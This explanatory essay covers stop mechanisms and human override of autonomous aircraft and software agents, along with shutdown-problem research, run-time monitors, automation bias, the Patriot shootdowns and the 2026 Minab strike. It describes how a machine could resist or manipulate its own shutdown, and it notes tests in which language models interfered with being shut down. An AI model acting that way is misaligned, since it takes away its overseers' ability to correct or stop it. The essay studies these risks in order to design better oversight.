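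Choosing a score for being shut down is hard. Suppose finishing a mission is worth 10, and the supervisor has a 0.5 chance of stopping the machine. The machine can lower that chance to 0.1 by interfering, or raise it to 0.9 by provoking the supervisor. Either action reduces the value of a finished mission from 10 to 9.

| Score for being stopped | Leave the button alone | Prevent a stop | Provoke a stop |
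|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15.0 | 10.1 | 18.9 |

Only the middle score gives the machine no reason to cause or prevent a stop, and that score has to change whenever the mission's prospects change. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) proposed making an AI indifferent to an event such as being stopped. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, the machine's score for being stopped includes a correction that is recalculated for each action. The correction equals the score the machine expects from the action if nobody presses the button, minus the score it would expect from shutting down without the correction.

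This removes the direct incentive to interfere, but it causes two other problems. Because the machine gets the same score whether or not the button is pressed, it plans as if nobody will ever press it. It also would not accept even a tiny loss in score to keep the button working in other machines it sets up. A planner that passed the ford survey to the second aircraft would have no reason to spend a few seconds passing on the stop command too.

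The machine can also gain by arranging to be stopped whenever things go badly. Soares and colleagues imagine a coin toss that scores 10 on heads and 0 on tails. If the machine just watches the toss, its expected score is 5. If it first builds a small arm that presses the shutdown button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads, so its expected score rises to 10. Similarly, an aircraft could score best by arranging to be shut down whenever the ford proved too deep, which is when the commander would most need its report.

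### Putting the stop first

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) takes up the problem that Soares and colleagues left open. It gives a machine five separate objectives in strict order of priority: deferring to people, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding large side effects and doing the task. Because the task comes last, no gain on it can compensate for resisting a stop. The paper proves that the chance of breaking a safety rule stays within a limit even if the machine has learned each objective slightly wrongly and plans imperfectly. The guarantee therefore depends on how well the machine has learned its objectives, and learning the wrong meaning of "defer" would be more than a slight error.

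A strict ranking also means that the machine obeys a stop order given by mistake. For the convoy, this is usually acceptable, because wrongly stopping the detour loses the mission at most the 10 points the detour was worth, and the supervisor can restart it. A planner that weighed each stop against its own estimates would sometimes save those points, but it would also ignore some correct stops. Calculating the value of asking is therefore a good way to decide when to consult the supervisor but a poor way to decide whether to obey.

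*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) modifies an existing goal so that the machine accepts shutdowns and updates. It meets four of the five requirements that Soares and colleagues set for the utility function, and an extension covers the remaining one, which concerns new machines. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) connects the two lines of research by treating the shutdown problem as a special case of an assistance game. Each possible action by the machine is paired with a yes or no for shutting down, and the machine may also block or cause its own shutdown.

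The problem has appeared in tests, where some language models interfered with attempts to shut them down, as *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) notes.

Researchers still disagree about how a machine should treat being shut down. Thornley's version requires it to shut down when someone presses the shutdown button, not to try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise to pursue its goals competently. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) makes the requirements depend on the circumstances, because stopping at once is not always desirable. It also drops the ban on causing a shutdown, since a machine about to do serious harm ought to encourage people to stop it. An aircraft with a failing camera should be free to tell the supervisor, "Stop this survey, the depth readings are wrong." But a badly designed planner could use the same freedom to persuade the supervisor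 to call off a difficult mission, so the supervisor needs to see the readings as well as the request.

*The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, examines whether machines that are each corrigible stay so when they interact. Suppose two rival countries each have a system that normally waits for human approval. If each system expects the other to act without waiting, delay puts both at a disadvantage, and both may act early. The convoy's two aircraft share a goal, so they don't put this pressure on each other. But an enemy whose machines never wait for approval would make *c*, the cost of delay, higher whenever the planner considered asking.

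## Building an override that works in time

A planner that has no reason to resist a stop order will still send an aircraft over the camp if the order arrives too late. Suppose an aircraft heading for the ford swerves to avoid a storm and its new route leads towards the camp. The supervisor has to notice, decide and get a command to the aircraft while it can still turn away. The command also has to suit the situation, because some ways of stopping do more harm than carrying on.

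### Kinds of override

| Override | Effect | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Veto | Rules out an action before it begins | A notice that describes the action, and time to answer |
| Pause | Holds the task so that it can continue later | A condition the machine can hold, and a limit on how long |
| Redirect | Gives the machine a new goal, route or limit | A planner that can replan from wherever the machine is |
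| Takeover | Puts a person in direct control | Working controls, a fast link and a skilled person who knows the situation |
| Abort | Ends the task | A safe state that the machine can reach from any point |
| Permanent shutdown | Keeps the machine from acting until someone restores it | A place to leave the machine, and control over who can restart it |

A veto is the easiest override because there is nothing to undo yet. Takeover is the hardest, especially from a distance. With a one-second delay each way, the supervisor steers using an image that is a second old, and each correction takes another second to arrive. By then, an aircraft flying at 20 metres per second is 40 metres past where the supervisor saw it.

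A supervisor whose only control is an abort button may put off using it, since a small doubt hardly justifies ending the mission. A pause button is better for small doubts, but the screen should show how long the pause can last. An aircraft with 40 minutes of fuel that is 15 minutes from home can circle for at most 25 minutes, or less if it keeps a reserve.

### Choosing a safe state

An aircraft that cuts its engine over a camp will come down among the tents, and a truck that brakes halfway across a ford may flood. Designers therefore have to choose a safe state for each part of the mission, and check whether the machine can reach that state and how long it can stay in it.

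Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, point out that ground vehicles and aircraft that can hover may stop in a safe place. Fixed-wing aircraft can't, but they can fly in circles, and a spacecraft can follow a safe orbit. Circling uses fuel, so it is safe only temporarily. The convoy's aircraft also need a rule for when to stop circling and fly home, and somewhere to come down if they can't get there.

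Where a ground vehicle stops matters more than how it brakes. Stopping on a railway crossing, around a blind bend or in a river is worse than driving another 50 metres, so a "stop" command may have to mean "stop at the next clear spot".

Stopping a software task halfway can be just as awkward, but designers can often make the stop harmless by changing the order of the steps. Suppose a software agent is moving the convoy's patients from one hospital's bed list to another's. If it cancels the old beds first, a stop between the two steps leaves the patients with no beds. If it books the new ones first, they end up with two each, which somebody can sort out later by phone.

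If a step such as a payment can't safely be left half done, the agent should finish it or undo it before halting. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that operate browsers, files and applications, lists rollback among the available controls. But nobody can roll back an email that has reached its recipient, so the override has to come before the agent sends it.

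### Twenty-five seconds

Suppose the aircraft flies straight towards the camp at 20 metres per second while the software and the supervisor deal with the new route:

| Step | Time | Distance flown by the end |
|---|---|---|
| The software detects that the route leads to the camp | 4 s | 80 m |
| The warning travels to the supervisor | 1 s | 100 m |
| The supervisor notices it | 6 s | 220 m |
| The supervisor decides | 8 s | 380 m |
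| The command travels back | 1 s | 400 m |
| The aircraft turns away | 5 s | 500 m |

The total is 25 seconds, or 500 metres. The last step slightly overstates the distance because an aircraft turning away no longer flies straight at the camp, but this error adds a margin of safety.

The software therefore has to start checking the route at least 500 metres before the limit, which is the edge of earshot, and the aircraft has to send the question at least 420 metres before it. If people in the nearest tent can hear the engine from 600 metres, the check has to start at least 1,100 metres from that tent, and the aircraft has to send the question at least 1,020 metres from it.

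At that distance, the supervisor's answer arrives when the aircraft has 100 metres left, which is just enough to turn. The authority table requires consent for flights near the camp, so if the supervisor has not answered by then, the aircraft turns away and the delay causes only a detour.

The supervisor takes up 14 of the 25 seconds. Halving both radio delays would save 20 metres, while a better alarm that halved the time to notice would save 60. Designers shouldn't base the budget on average times, because if the supervisor is busy and takes twice as long over both steps, the total rises to 39 seconds and 780 metres. A tailwind that raises the aircraft's ground speed to 30 metres per second increases the distance covered in the original 25 seconds from 500 metres to 750.

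The aircraft can also circle outside earshot while it waits. A slow answer then uses up fuel and daylight but doesn't bring the aircraft any closer to the camp.

Hobbs and colleagues explain the underlying problem with a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit the wall, so it has broken no rule, but it can't avoid doing so. They call a state safe only if the machine can keep within its limits from then on. For a vehicle that brakes steadily, the distance it needs is

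d = vT + v² / 2a

where *v* is its speed, *T* is the delay before it starts to brake and *a* is how hard it brakes. At 10 metres per second, a truck that brakes at 4 metres per second squared stops in 12.5 metres. If the order to brake takes the same 20 seconds as in the table, the truck travels 200 metres before it starts braking, so better brakes would hardly help.

### A stop path outside the planner

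The stop command should not pass through the planner, because a planner that has crashed may never act on it. On the aircraft, a separate receiver can send the command straight to the autopilot, which already stores the circle. The planner and the stop path also need separate power and, if possible, separate sources of position, because one jammer can disrupt both if they rely on the same satellite receiver.

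The same separation works for limits. Hobbs and colleagues describe run time assurance, in which a monitor watches the machine and the commands from its main controller, and a simple backup controller steps in when a command would break a limit. Engineers can verify the monitor and the backup without analysing the planner, so verification doesn't get harder as the planner grows more complex, and they needn't repeat it after every update. Hobbs and colleagues caution that people still need some confidence in the planner.

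For the camp, the monitor would repeatedly check whether the aircraft could still turn away in time. If the aircraft came within 100 metres of the edge of earshot without the commander's approval, the monitor would turn it away. This would work even with the link down and the supervisor looking elsewhere.

The designers have to decide when the planner gets control back. In an unlatched system, the planner regains control as soon as the aircraft is clear of the limit. If the planner still ranked the short route highest, it would then head for the camp again, and the aircraft would zigzag along the boundary. A latched system keeps control until a further condition is met, such as the monitor accepting a new route.

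Newer filters avoid the sudden switch by changing the main controller's command only as much as the limit requires. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) applies one such method, control barrier functions, to the VISTA F-16, a research jet.

A monitor can fail as well. Hobbs and colleagues recommend checking that each component sends a regular "heartbeat" signal and that its data are plausible. The monitor's response can also do harm, for example if it turns one aircraft away from the camp and into the path of the other.

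Commands need authentication, or anyone with a suitable radio could stop the mission. A digital signature shows who sent a command, and a sequence number lets the machine reject a genuine command that an enemy has recorded and sent again. But strict checks can reject a genuine stop command if a key has expired. Since a false stop usually does less damage than a false restart, it makes sense to require more proof for a restart.

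After ordering a stop, the supervisor needs to know what the machine is doing. An aircraft may still be flying towards the camp when the supervisor sees "command received". A useful confirmation gives the aircraft's measured position and heading, its safe state, and how long it can stay in that state, such as "circling north of the bridge, 25 minutes left".

Orders can conflict even if only the commander may restart a stopped aircraft, because the commander may send it to the ford without having heard about the stop. The stop should hold until the commander explicitly releases it. The one exception is a manoeuvre to avoid a collision, which should interrupt even a circle that the supervisor ordered.

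### When the link is down

None of this reaches an aircraft that has lost its link, so the supervisor's instructions must already be on board. FAA's *5-2-9 Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Lost Link* (2016), a notice from the US aviation regulator to air traffic controllers, counts a link as lost if either direction fails. If only the uplink fails, the supervisor may still get a clear picture from the aircraft but can't command it. If only the downlink fails, the aircraft may still obey, so it is worth sending the stop command even though nobody can confirm that it worked.

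According to the notice, a lost-link procedure should include at least a route, altitudes, points at which to circle, communications procedures, and places to end the flight deliberately if the aircraft can't be recovered. Some aircraft automatically transmit the code 7400 when the link fails. Under FAA's *Section 2. Beacon/ADS-B Systems*, part of the standing order for controllers, a controller who sees that code looks up the aircraft's procedure and coordinates with others so that the aircraft can follow it.

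Predictability matters in these rules because controllers can keep other traffic away from an aircraft only if they know where it is going. Flightradar24's *Squawk 7400* reports that Britain has also adopted the code and that controllers there treat an aircraft that strays far from its agreed route like any unknown aircraft.

Controllers also need time. After a simulation, FAA researchers suggested telling controllers about a lost link within two minutes and keeping the aircraft from turning until at least four minutes after controllers receive its route. The convoy's aircraft would fly 4.8 kilometres in those four minutes, quite possibly over the camp. Advice for busy controlled airspace may therefore not suit a small aircraft on a short survey, which needs its own procedure.

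Standards are still developing. *RTCA publishes new guidance for UAS in case command and control link* (Unmanned Airspace) describes DO-400, a set of procedures from the standards body RTCA that would become official guidance only after formal consideration by the FAA. Part 108, a proposed US rule for drones that fly beyond their operator's sight, would require operators to ensure good communications coverage, particularly for lost links, according to *New BVLOS Rule Proposes Comprehensive Pathway for Routine Operations* (Inside Unmanned Systems). *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the final version was still under federal review on 3 December 2026.

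### Automatic ground collision avoidance

In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 over Arizona passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor, in another aircraft, radioed "two recover" three times to the unconscious student. At about the third call, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) took control, rolled the jet level and pulled it up less than 3,000 feet above the ground, according to Hobbs and colleagues.

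With Auto GCAS, the machine supervises the person, which reverses the usual roles. The system continually predicts the path the jet would take if it began a recovery now, and compares that path, plus a safety buffer, with a stored map of the terrain. If the two meet, the system rolls the wings level and climbs at 5 g. *Point of Recovery*, Shapiro's article in Air Force magazine, adds that the system first prompts the pilot to act, and that it returns control once the jet is on a safe path. A pilot can dive steeply at the ground without triggering the system as long as there is still room to pull out.

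The collision avoidance system's designers gave first priority to doing no harm, second to not interfering, and third to preventing collisions. Hobbs and colleagues report that this order was critical to the system's acceptance. The system stays inactive during landing and refuelling, and when a component it depends on has failed.

Much of the design effort went into avoiding nuisance activations. In a 1995 study, pilots flew at the ground at various speeds and angles, and started a recovery when they reached their limit of comfort. They then rated their anxiety and the timing. From the results, the engineers decided that a recovery counts as nuisance-free if it starts less than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which the jet could still clear the ground.

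Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, interviewed 15 test pilots and found that the lack of false alarms contributed most to their trust in the system. During development, one pilot said that a single false activation would probably make pilots switch it off. The pilots also liked two arrows on the cockpit display that move toward each other as an activation approaches. Lyons and colleagues warn that pilots could use the arrows to fly closer to the ground than they otherwise would.

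Pilots can switch Auto-GCAS off or choose a smaller buffer for low flying, but they have limited control during a recovery. The test team originally let them override it at any time. NLR's *Increasing implementation of Auto Ground Collision Avoidance Systems (Auto-GCAS on civilian airliners)*, from the Dutch aerospace research centre, quotes Mark Skoog as saying this changed because a 0.3-second override in the wrong direction made the aircraft lose hundreds of feet of height. The system described there locks out the pilot's roll and yaw inputs during a recovery but lets the pilot pull up harder, within limits. The pilot can still disengage it entirely with a switch on the control stick or by pushing the stick with 19 pounds of force, neither of which is likely to happen by accident.

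Automatic ground collision avoidance has a good record. Shapiro reports 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure in tests that ended in 2010. If those tests resembled real emergencies, the true failure rate is unlikely to be above about one in 560. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. It also says the system can prevent 98% of F-16 crashes in which a working aircraft hits the ground, a type of crash that causes 75% of F-16 deaths.

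Saves are harder to count than crashes because someone has to judge what would have happened otherwise. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* describes three F-22 incidents. The Air Force Safety Center counts all three as saves, while the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, is sure of only one.

The convoy's monitor can use the same logic with different settings. A false recovery in an F-16 can ruin an attack, whereas turning away from the camp unnecessarily wastes a minute at most, so the monitor can act much earlier than the last second and a half. The override also has to work differently, because the supervisor's command takes a second to arrive, whereas an F-16 pilot can reach the switch at once. If an aircraft can lose hundreds of feet from 0.3 seconds of wrong input, nobody should be able to override a last-moment recovery by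 radio. The supervisor should change the monitor's settings only before the aircraft gets close.

### Interrupting software agents

Software agents commonly give people four ways to intervene. A plan preview lists the steps before the agent starts. Step confirmation makes the agent wait for approval before an action such as a purchase. Interruption lets the user stop the agent or change the task partway through. Takeover lets the user operate the browser or application, for example to type a password, and then return control to the agent.

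A preview can soon go out of date. Chen and colleagues note that windows change on their own and that a permission prompt may appear after the agent has made its plan. A confirmation can go out of date too. If a user approves a payment of £40 and the page updates to £400 before the agent clicks, the agent makes a payment the user never approved. The agent therefore has to check that the amount is the same just before it clicks. After a takeover, it has to read the whole screen again, since the user may have changed more than the password.

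Designers should decide which steps need confirmation based on their consequences. As Chen and colleagues point out, a single click can confirm a destructive operation, and one typed command can do the work of many clicks. Being able to interrupt the agent doesn't replace confirmation, because the user may react too late. If an agent acts every two seconds and the user needs 14 seconds to notice and decide, as the convoy's supervisor does, the agent takes seven more actions before the user can stop it. This may not matter if the agent is reading web pages, but it does if one of those actions deletes a folder.

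Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, measured how well agents handle changed instructions. Their benchmark, InterruptBench, uses 165 tasks on websites such as an online shop, a forum and a map. The user's message adds a requirement, corrects a mistake or withdraws a detail, and by default it arrives 60% of the way through the task.

When the message added a requirement, Claude Opus 4.5, the best of six models, completed 91 of the 165 tasks (55%). Without the message, it met the full requirements in 22. The three open-weight models completed about 22% to 30%. Most successes came within ten actions of the message, so agents still struggling after that rarely recovered. Agents almost always failed if they never received a correction, so those messages mattered most. Messages withdrawing a detail mattered least because many agents would have finished correctly anyway.

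Much stronger models have since come out, so these scores probably understate what agents can do now. The benchmark is also a weak test of overrides in the stricter sense, because none of its messages is an order to stop. An agent could pass every task and still finish a purchase after the user pressed stop. To test that, researchers would have to count the actions an agent takes after the order and examine what it leaves behind.

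### How stops fail

| Failure | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The stop arrives late | Confirmations regularly take longer than the time budget allows | Ask earlier, or let the onboard monitor act |
| It halts one machine of several | Another machine heads for the same place soon afterwards | Stop the task on every machine |
| It leaves the plan to resume | The task is still in the queue | Cancel the task and require new approval |
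| It never took effect | The screen shows "stopped" as soon as someone presses the button | Show measured position and speed |

The planner can cause the second failure even when it works as designed. If the supervisor stops the aircraft on its way to the ford, the planner may treat it as unavailable and send the other one, continuing the survey the supervisor meant to stop. Software agents pose a similar problem when they start other agents or schedule jobs, because closing the first agent's window may not stop the rest. Revoking the permissions they all share is more reliable.

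A stopped plan can resume after a restart, a change of battery or a change of supervisor. In the convoy example, the commander's own directive can also make it resume. Suppose the supervisor stops the survey at 16:14 because there are people on the riverbank, and the aircraft circles nearby. At 16:20 the link fails. If the bridge is unusable and the commander can't be reached, the directive allows the aircraft to survey the ford without asking. Both conditions now hold, so the aircraft flies back to the riverbank. To prevent this, the directive needs another line that ends its permission as soon as anyone stops the survey.

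## Keeping the supervisor able to use the override

An override can also fail because nobody uses it. Suppose the planner has proposed 40 routes for the convoy's aircraft over several missions, and the supervisor has found nothing wrong with any of them. Route 41 passes over the edge of the camp because new tents have gone up since the last map update. The onboard monitor uses the same map, so it does not react. The supervisor has a recent photograph of the camp open in another window, but only glances at the route before approving it.

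### Why people don't intervene

That approval is a case of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or to miss what it fails to flag. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) measured both errors in a simulated flight task. Some participants had a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect, and others had only the instruments. People without the aid caught 97% of the events they were watching for, while those with it caught 59% of the events it failed to announce. When the aid gave wrong advice, most people followed it, even though instruments they knew to be accurate contradicted it.

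Skipping a check can look sensible at the time. If a planner is right 99 times in 100 and a proper check takes a minute, the supervisor spends 100 minutes to find one error. This is worthwhile only if the error is serious. The supervisor cannot tell beforehand which plan contains it.

A supervisor who has watched a screen for an hour may also have lost track of where the aircraft are and why, and would have to work that out again before judging whether to stop them. The eight seconds allowed for a decision in the convoy's stop chain do not include time for this.

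Cook and Smallman (2013), in *Human-Centered Command and Control of Future Autonomous Systems*, interviewed 27 experts on uncrewed systems and concluded that existing displays did not meet even current needs. Designers tend to keep old displays when the job changes. An operator who flies one aircraft needs to know its altitude and fuel level, whereas a supervisor of several needs to know whether the mission is still on course. For the convoy, a screen full of flight data could leave out the number the supervisor needs most, the distance to the edge of earshot.

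Organisations can also discourage people from stopping a machine. A supervisor should stop the aircraft when the chance that something is wrong exceeds

cost of a needless stop / (cost of a needless stop + cost of a missed error)

If a needless stop loses the mission 2 points and a flight over the camp loses it 20, the supervisor should stop the aircraft when the chance of such a flight is above 2/22, or about 9%. But if the supervisor expects equal blame for either mistake, because the planner would share the blame only for a bad flight, they will stop it only when the chance is above 50%. They will then let the aircraft continue in many cases where the commander would want a stop.

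### Experiments on following a machine's advice

In *Automation Bias in Intelligent Time Critical Decision Support Systems*, Cummings (2004) found automation bias in a task close to real command, in which operators redirected missiles in flight to targets that had just appeared. The bias appeared when the decision aid recommended a single course of action. Cummings warned that time pressure makes the problem worse, because people stop looking for contrary evidence once a computer has offered an answer.

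Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants first identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, then received advice from either a human analyst or an AI system and could change their answer. The researchers varied how thoroughly the adviser was said to have been tested, and measured each person's knowledge and experience of AI.

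People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. People also deferred more to an adviser described as highly competent. The participants were members of the public with nothing at stake, so the size of the effect may not carry over to trained officers. Still, if an army gives everyone a short introductory course on AI, as some plan to, the course could move people from mild distrust to the level of knowledge at which they rely on it too much.

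Longer training may not be enough either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, reports a 2025 trial in which 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training on AI worked through six cases. Those who saw sound advice from a language model scored 84.9% on average. Those who saw advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases scored 73.3%, although every doctor was free to ignore the advice. Doctors differ from drone supervisors, but they had relevant professional expertise, unlike most participants in this kind of research.

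In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook and colleagues, 2024), participants saw brief images of possible targets, decided whether each was an enemy or a civilian, and then heard a robot agree or disagree at random. When the robot disagreed, they usually changed their decision, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, the level expected from guessing. The images were hard to judge, and people seem to rely on advice most when they are unsure. If a machine is most accurate on clear cases, people may therefore trust it most on the cases where it is least reliable.

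### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is an American air defence system whose software tracks and classifies objects in the air and can fire by itself in automatic mode. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people.

In the early hours of 23 March, a Patriot battery destroyed a British Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry reported in 2004 that the software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The classification rules covered missiles from around the world and were broader than the threat from Iraq required.

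The Patriot crew saw the symbol for such a missile apparently heading for them. The system had sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically but received no reply, probably because the Tornado's equipment had lost power. Much of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had less information about the wider airspace than other units did. They had about a minute to decide.

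The crew's training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, but spent little time on recognising false alarms. The board thought that if the crew had held fire longer, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. The crew made the decision, but almost all the information they had in that minute came from the system they were supposed to check.

Within days, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot fired at the radar and destroyed it without hurting anyone. On 2 April, a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White. This time the software had classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. According to Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), headquarters told the battery to bring its launchers to "ready". The battery was in automatic mode, so the missiles left as soon as the launchers were ready,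 though nobody had ordered them to fire and the people involved thought that decision was still to come.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 on Patriot's performance in the 2003 Iraq war. It found that the operating method was largely automatic and operators learned to trust the software. This approach suits defence against heavy missile attacks, but Patriot engaged only nine ballistic missiles in the war, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. The board called for changes to software, displays and training to give operators more involvement and control. It also criticised the identification equipment and the poor links between air defence units.

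A good classifier can still be dangerous. If it mistakes one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, 41,000 sorties produce about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of the alarms are false. If it mistakes one in 1,000, about 41 of the 50 alarms are false. A crew that has only heard "99.9% accurate" will expect most alarms to be real.

Hawley, an Army psychologist who studied Patriot for decades, argues in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that crews of highly automated systems need more expertise than other crews, because they have to spot the rare cases when the machine is wrong. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares Patriot with the Navy's Aegis system and attributes part of the difference in how crews use automation to the two services' training and doctrine. Keeping people more involved does not guarantee that they will judge correctly.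 In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, an Aegis cruiser, shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The crew believed the airliner was descending towards them, although the ship's own data showed it climbing.

### How much one person can supervise

If each machine can safely be neglected for 300 seconds and then needs 60 seconds of attention, the formula for vehicles per supervisor gives 300/60 + 1 = 6. Each machine needs one minute of attention in every six, so six machines take up all of the supervisor's time, leaving none to read a message from the commander or look at a photograph of the camp.

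An alarm from one of the six machines therefore waits an average of 30 seconds while the supervisor finishes with another. In that time, an aircraft flying at 20 metres per second covers 600 metres, more than the convoy's entire stopping budget of 500 metres. With two machines, the supervisor is busy a third of the time and the average wait is 10 seconds, or 200 metres. The formula therefore gives a ceiling on the number of machines in calm conditions, and a commander who wants a usable override should stay well below it.

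Cook and Smallman note that earlier attempts to give one operator several aircraft, such as the Air Force's programme for the Predator drone, had limited success. They also report that control systems were already under strain with one vehicle per crew. Software has improved greatly since 2013, but they point out that future supervisors will have the same attention and memory as today's operators.

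In the Air Force's trials, a single company's software generated 6,000 plans in an hour. Reviewing them all at 30 seconds each would take 50 hours, so a person with one hour could look at only 120, or 2%. Thirty seconds is also short for judging whether a plan serves its purpose, and at five minutes each the person would get through 12. Ranking the plans with software first makes the task possible, but the ranking then determines which plans nobody sees.

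Splitting the work among more people helps only if they have different information. If one reviewer catches 80% of errors, two who work independently catch 96%, but two who read the same outdated database catch no more of its errors than one does.

### The Minab strike and the September 2026 hearing

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the town of Minab. Torpey (2026), in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*, reports that more than 150 people died, including at least 123 children. A July letter to the Pentagon requesting the complete investigation cites reports of at least 175 deaths (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026).

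The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI on 16 September, with the strike in the background. The notice for the hearing, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International USA, the Institute for Innovative Governance, the Carnegie Endowment, Human Rights Watch and the University of Massachusetts Boston. Its topics include decision-support systems, autonomous weapons and the loss of meaningful human control. In *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, Oliverio (2026) reports that witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions that AI has shaped.

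Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for United Nations talks in June, explains why the concern extends beyond weapons that fire by themselves. Armed forces now use AI when they choose targets, select the kind of force and weigh likely civilian casualties, so a person who approves the final strike may have had no part in those earlier decisions.

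Two days after the hearing, Bloomberg published an account of the Pentagon's unreleased review, based on information from officials involved in it. According to Torpey's summary of that account, US databases had listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard for years. Satellite images show that walls and separate entrances had cut the school off from the neighbouring base by about 2017. An analyst noticed changes in 2019, but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. After the site was entered into the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for combining intelligence and supporting targeting decisions, the system recommended it as a target for the first day.

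AI's general role in the campaign is well established. In *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Klare (2026) reports that senior officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify priority targets and help choose weapons. Accounts of Maven's role in this particular strike depend on unnamed officials, though they had direct knowledge of the review. They said the false label came from old data, not from the software. Some staff expected Maven to flag stale or contradictory records, and it is unclear why. This is the second form of automation bias, in which people treat the absence of a warning as evidence that someone has checked.

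Accounts differ on the role of Anthropic's model Claude, which was part of the system. *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* (Summers, 2026) says that Maven, running Claude, helped generate and prioritise targets. The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* says that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Neither account shows that Claude had any part in selecting the school.

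A UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by launching an indiscriminate attack, and that its failure to verify the target "went beyond mere negligence". Consortium News' *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre* (2026) relays a CNN report in which two sources said that senior commanders ignored warnings because they did not want to delay the target lists. If that is right, better displays would have made little difference, because people did raise doubts and their superiors ignored them. The report is second-hand, and it is hard to reconcile with accounts of staff who trusted the software and saw no problem.

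Officials reply that people remain in charge. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told a Senate committee, "We follow the law and humans make decisions," KTVZ reports. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, has said that humans make the final decisions on strikes, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Drones and the War in Iran*. Palantir denies responsibility for the underlying data or for finding gaps in it, and says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. The Pentagon has declined to discuss the incident while its investigation continues. An official quoted by KEYT said findings reached Central Command in April, but the failures went back years and needed further examination.

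The witnesses never claimed that the machine fired by itself, so these answers do not contradict them. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado also made the final decision, but a person can do that without adding any judgment of their own.

The pace of the campaign left little room for judgment. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and work on target lists took minutes instead of hours. The team at Central Command responsible for reducing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody from the Pentagon's civilian harm teams reviewed the site beforehand. One person checking 1,000 targets in an eight-hour shift would have 29 seconds for each. Ten people would have nearly five minutes for each, which is long enough to look for a school's website or open an online map. This school had a website and appeared on Google Maps. Staff can check targets long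 before a war starts, so the calculation is a better guide to the value of the lost posts than to what happened that day.

Just Security cites reporting that operators of Israel's Lavender targeting system often treated its recommendations as though they were human decisions. An organisation can't find out whether its staff relied too much on AI if it doesn't know whether they used it. When asked about reported AI-enabled strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, the US department said it could not determine whether AI had played a part, according to Tech Policy Press' *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*.

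### Which remedies help

Some evidence supports showing people how uncertain the machine is. McGuirl and Sarter (2006) had 30 pilots fly a simulator with an aid that diagnosed ice on the wings or tail. Pilots who saw a continually updated estimate of the aid's confidence stalled less often and were more likely to reverse a response that was not working. But in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020), Zhang, Liao and Bellamy found that confidence scores helped people match their trust to the AI's reliability without making their joint decisions more accurate. A score also helps only if it drops when the machine is likely to be wrong. Software reading the Minab record could have reported very high confidence that the database listed a military site.

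Explanations may do little to help a supervisor catch a bad recommendation. Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong. Cummings's result with a single recommendation is a reason to list alternatives, but three similar plans based on the same wrong assumption give the supervisor no real choice. For the ford, one alternative should be to send nobody.

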